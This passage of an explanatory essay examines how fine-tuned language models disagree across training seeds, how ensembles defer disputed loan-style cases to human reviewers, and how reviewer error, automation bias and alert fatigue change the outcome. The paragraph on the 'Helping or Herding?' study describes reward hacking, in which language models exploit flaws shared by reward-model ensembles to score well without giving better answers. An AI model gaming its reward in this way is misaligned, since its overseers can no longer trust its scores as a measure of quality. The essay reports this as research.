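Banerjee and colleagues tested the score on four datasets. MRPC contains pairs of sentences that may or may not mean the same thing, and SST-2 contains movie reviews labeled positive or negative. They fine-tuned two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on both. The other two datasets are Adult, the census income data, and Bank, which records whether customers opened a term deposit. They converted each Adult and Bank record into sentences and used these to fine-tune a larger model, T0.

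For each combination of model and dataset, the study kept 100 fine-tuned models whose error rates were within three percentage points of the best. The average of all 100 serves as a proxy for a very large ensemble. The study then drew 500 smaller ensembles of each size from these 100, with sizes ranging from 1 to 30 models.

They call an error that doesn't go to review an audit risk, and a correct answer that goes to review needlessly an audit cost. For every 1,000 MRPC cases, the published averages for BERT work out as follows:

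| | One model | Three models | Ten models | Thirty models | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, not reviewed | 725 | 668 | 664 | 663 | 603 |
| Right, reviewed (audit cost) | 124 | 190 | 195 | 194 | 253 |
| Wrong, not reviewed (audit risk) | 68 | 36 | 29 | 27 | 17 |
| Wrong, reviewed | 83 | 105 | 111 | 116 | 127 |

Three models miss about half as many errors as one, and adding more models helps less. The same pattern holds for the other combinations:

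| | Missed errors: one model | Ten | All 100 | Sent to review: one model | Ten | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC, RoBERTa | 6.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| SST-2, BERT | 3.2% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 15% | 19% | 24% |
| Bank, T0 | 10.2% | 8.2% | 5.4% | 24% | 26% | 36% |
| Adult, T0 | 8.6% | 6.6% | 5.0% | 25% | 28% | 35% |

In the paper's detailed results for MRPC, the share of cases sent to review rises from 21% with one model to 38% with an ensemble of 100, although the paper's discussion says the share falls as the ensemble grows. Averaging should produce a rise, because if one model is confidently wrong and other seeds disagree with it, the average probability moves toward 0.5 and the case goes to review.

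Larger ensembles miss fewer errors partly because they send more cases to the expert. On MRPC, moving from one BERT model to 100 prevents 51 missed errors per 1,000 cases but adds 173 reviews. A single model with a stricter cut-off would also miss fewer errors, and Banerjee and colleagues don't compare ensembles of different sizes at the same review rate.

The gap between 30 models and 100 probably comes mostly from the cut-off, which the researchers set 0.01 lower for the smaller ensembles. Per 1,000 MRPC cases, an ensemble of 30 leaves 72 unreviewed that the full 100 would send to the expert, but sends only 2 that the full 100 would not. Chance differences between ensembles would produce mismatches in both directions.

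The comparison also favors the smaller ensembles somewhat, because their members are all among the 100 models. If the lender compared an ensemble of 30 with 100 newly trained models, the two groups' average credences would typically differ by about a third more.

### Estimating the disagreement from one model

Fine-tuning a large model many times is expensive. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, try to predict which cases other seeds would dispute by examining only one fine-tuned model. Their measure, local stability, also uses shifted copies of the input:

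stability = average of f(xᵢ) − average of |f(x) − f(xᵢ)|

Here f is the model's credence in the label it predicts for x, and the xᵢ are 30 shifted copies of x. Suppose the credence for x is 0.95. If half the copies also receive 0.95 and the other half receive 0.45, the average is 0.70 and the average change is 0.25, so the stability is only 0.45.

To check the measure, they fine-tuned 40 models with different seeds on each of six tabular datasets, using 64, 128 or 512 training examples. On German Credit with 512 examples, the 40 models did not all agree on about 23% of the test cases, and an average pair disagreed on about 7%. More training data didn't reliably reduce the share of disputed cases. Between 64 and 512 examples, it fell from 19% to 8% on a dataset about cars but rose from 6% to 18% on one about heart disease.

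They then ranked the test cases by stability and by how often pairs of the 40 models disagreed about them. The table gives the strength of the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. These are the results with 128 training examples:

| Dataset | One model's confidence | One model's local stability |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Bank | 0.57 | 0.84 |
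| Car | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Diabetes | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| German Credit | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Heart | 0.46 | 0.90 |

On four of the six datasets, stability predicted disagreement much better than confidence did. Stability was also faster to compute. On Adult, training one model and calculating its stability scores took 24 minutes, while training and running 100 models took about nine hours.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the measure again and found almost no correlation with disagreement on Adult (0.01) or Bank (0.07). But they calculated it for one fixed label instead of the label the model predicts, so the retest doesn't show that the original measure fails. If a model is 98% sure that a customer will not open a deposit, and small shifts don't change this, the original measure gives about 0.98. The fixed-label version can give 0.02, as though the prediction were very unstable.

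Another of their measures, local consistency, is a better test. For a single model and two labels, it equals Hamman and colleagues' stability minus 0.5 if the shifted copies still favor the predicted label on average. Its correlation with disagreement was 0.71 on Adult and 0.80 on Bank. The correlations for a single model's margin, which ranks cases exactly as its confidence does, were 0.73 and 0.79. In these experiments, shifting the input gave almost no improvement over confidence in predicting disagreement.

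The conflict is hard to explain because the two studies used the same base model and fine-tuning method on these datasets. They may have used different amounts of training data, and they shifted the inputs differently. Until someone resolves the conflict, a lender should retrain a few dozen models at least once and check whether stability predicts their disagreements better than confidence does.

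Hamman and colleagues also applied the measure to about 100,000 hospital records. They report that 20% of predictions were confident but unstable, using a threshold of 0.75 for both confidence and stability. "Unstable" here means a low score on the measure, because they fine-tuned only one model on these records and so could not check whether other seeds reversed the predictions.

In the same breakdown, 22% of predictions fall in the opposite group, with low confidence but high stability. Under the published formula, this group should be empty. Each copy contributes f(xᵢ) − |f(x) − f(xᵢ)| to the score, which is never more than f(x), so stability can't exceed confidence. The researchers may have calculated the two quantities for different labels. Because the reported results conflict with the formula, the 20% figure is also unreliable.

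Their theorem gives little protection in practice either. It states that, under certain assumptions, the credence of an ideal target model is at least the stability score minus ε, with probability at least 1 − exp(−kε²/32), where k is the number of copies. With 30 copies and an ε of 0.2, the guaranteed probability is only about 4%. Raising it to 95% at the same ε would take about 2,400 copies. The theorem also requires ε to exceed a quantity that the researchers say they can't calculate.

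### What the fine-tuning seed leaves unchanged

All 100 models in each of Banerjee and colleagues' ensembles share one pretrained base. For BERT and RoBERTa, the seed determined the initial weights of the final layer, the order of the data and the dropout. For T0, training changed only a small set of added weights. If the base learned something false about an occupation or a neighborhood, every fine-tuned model may repeat it, and the models will then agree.

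On Bank, the full ensemble of 100 still missed 29% of its own errors. Some of these misses may come from the models' shared base, and some from customers whose choices nobody could have predicted from their records. Only models with different bases could help separate the two explanations.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) made such a comparison in *Helping or Herding?* using reward models, which score a language model's answers during training as a substitute for human judgment. A language model can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring and produce answers that score well without being better. The researchers built some ensembles from reward models that differed only in the fine-tuning seed and others from reward models that also differed in the pretraining seed. The ensembles with different pretraining seeds worked better, which suggests that varying only the fine-tuning seed misses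 some of the uncertainty. But language models still exploited errors that all the reward models in an ensemble shared, even when each had been pretrained with a different seed.

Those models were small by current standards, and more recent evidence covers more seeds but not larger models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Most runs trained similarly, with a few outliers. As with the CIFAR-10 networks, similar overall behavior doesn't show that the runs would agree on an individual case.

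Developers of the largest commercial models don't appear to publish how much results vary between pretraining seeds. A full training run is so expensive that they have little reason to repeat one just to measure this. A lender that buys access to such a model can fine-tune it several times, if the developer allows this, but can't find out what result a model from another pretraining run would have given for the same applicant.

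### Repeated answers from one model

Asking one language model the same question 20 times takes much less computation than training 20 models with different seeds. Its answers can vary because it usually picks each word at random, according to probabilities it calculates. This variation is not cross-seed disagreement, because the model's weights are the same every time. Some services let users set a "seed" for these random choices, but that seed is unrelated to how the developer trained the model.

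If a fine-tuned model recommends refusing B in 30% of its answers, asking it 20 times will produce about six refusals, and asking it 1,000 times will give a more precise estimate of that rate. But a model from another training run might recommend refusal in 5% or 70% of its answers, and asking the original model more times would not reveal this.

Variation between one model's repeated answers and variation between training seeds can each occur without the other. If the lender sets the model to always pick the most probable word, its answers barely vary, yet models from other seeds may still contradict it. If instead every model recommended refusal in exactly half its answers, repeating a question would often produce conflicting answers, even though changing the training seed made no difference.

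Checking repeated answers from the same model is still worthwhile. An applicant shouldn't lose a loan because of randomness in a single answer, and the lender can fix that by taking the majority of many answers. But agreement among them shows only that this model would probably give the same answer again.

### When review reduces errors and when it adds them

Suppose a lender's ensemble decides 900 of 1,000 cases and is wrong about 45 of them. It sends the other 100, on which the seeds disagree, to loan officers. The result depends on who makes more mistakes on those 100 cases:

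| | Model wrong on 40% of disputed cases, officers on 20% | Model wrong on 20%, officers on 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Total errors without review | 85 | 65 |
| Total errors with review | 65 | 85 |
| Share of cases sent to review | 10% | 10% |
| Error rate on cases the ensemble decides | 5% | 5% |

Review prevents 20 errors in one situation and adds 20 in the other. The last two rows are the same in both, so a lender that measures only coverage and accuracy on the covered cases can't tell whether its reviewers are helping.

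Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, build this point into a method for deciding whether an AI system is ready to use. They calculate the reliability of the whole system, including the human reviewers:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is coverage, a is the AI's success rate on the cases it decides, and h is the reviewers' success rate on the rest. With officers who are right 80% of the time, the lender's system has a reliability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80, or 93.5%. With officers who are right 60% of the time, it is 91.5%. The rate of deferral, 1 − c, doesn't determine h.

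The lender can't take h from the officers' general record either. Chatrath and colleagues point out that the rule selects which cases reach reviewers, and those cases may be harder than average. If the lender changes the rule, h may change too. They recommend measuring h on the cases actually sent to review or stating it as an assumption. They also suggest reporting the lowest h at which the system still meets its target. If the lender's target were 93%, its officers would have to be right at least 75% of the time, before any allowance for sampling error.

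In one case study, 16 AI systems audited patients' medical records in 750 cases and sent their less confident answers to human review. Two of the systems were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time on their own. To reach 76% accuracy with human review included, the first had to send 39.2% of cases to a human, while the slightly less accurate second system had to send only 29.6%. The systems chose cases for review by their stated confidence, not by disagreement between seeds, and the review percentages depend on an assumed success rate for reviewers.

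Banerjee and colleagues assume that the expert is always right. Their MRPC results look different without that assumption. The table gives total errors per 1,000 cases for different reviewer error rates, assuming that the rate is the same whichever ensemble chose the cases:

| Reviewers' error rate | One model | All 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 151 | 144 |
| 0% | 68 | 17 |
| 20% | 109 | 93 |
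| 40% | 151 | 169 |

With perfect reviewers, the ensemble of 100 leaves a quarter as many errors as the single model. Most of that advantage disappears if reviewers are wrong 20% of the time. If they are wrong more than about 29% of the time, the single model does better because it sends reviewers fewer cases. At 40%, reviewing the ensemble's disputed cases is worse than not reviewing them.

### Reviewers who disagree, defer or run out of time

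Passing a disputed case to a person can replace one arbitrary choice with another. If two officers are each wrong on 20% of disputed cases, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 32% of those cases. If each is wrong on 40%, they will disagree on 48%, which is also how often two training runs disagree about B if 40% of runs refuse.

Experts can disagree this much in practice. In 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two separate committees review 882 of its submissions. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of them, and about half the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had repeated the process (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). A lender could measure its own officers' consistency by having two officers decide the same sample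 of disputed files without knowing each other's decisions.

Reviewers may also copy the model's answer. Suppose the model is wrong on 40% of disputed cases and officers working alone are wrong on 20%. If the officers accept the model's answer without checking it in half the cases, their error rate rises to 30%, and the review prevents 10 errors per 100 cases instead of 20. If they always accept it, the lender pays for the review but it prevents no errors.

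*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms when given suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A lender could reduce the influence of wrong suggestions by asking loan officers to record their own decision before showing them the model's.

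A rule that sends more cases to review also leaves reviewers less time for each one. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the safety alerts they received when prescribing drugs. Many of those alerts were unhelpful, so overriding them was often reasonable, but frequent needless alerts can teach people to dismiss useful ones too. On MRPC, the 100-model ensemble was already right on two-thirds of the cases it sent to review.

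Suppose a lender has 100 disputed cases, and its model is wrong on 40% of them. Its officers have time to review only 50 carefully, with an error rate of 20%. If they rush through all 100 and their error rate rises to 35%, they make 35 errors. If they review 50 carefully and leave the rest to the model, the officers make 10 errors and the model makes 20, for a total of 30. The lender should therefore refer only as many cases as its officers can review carefully, and choose those where, as in the treatment example, a review is most likely to improve the decision.
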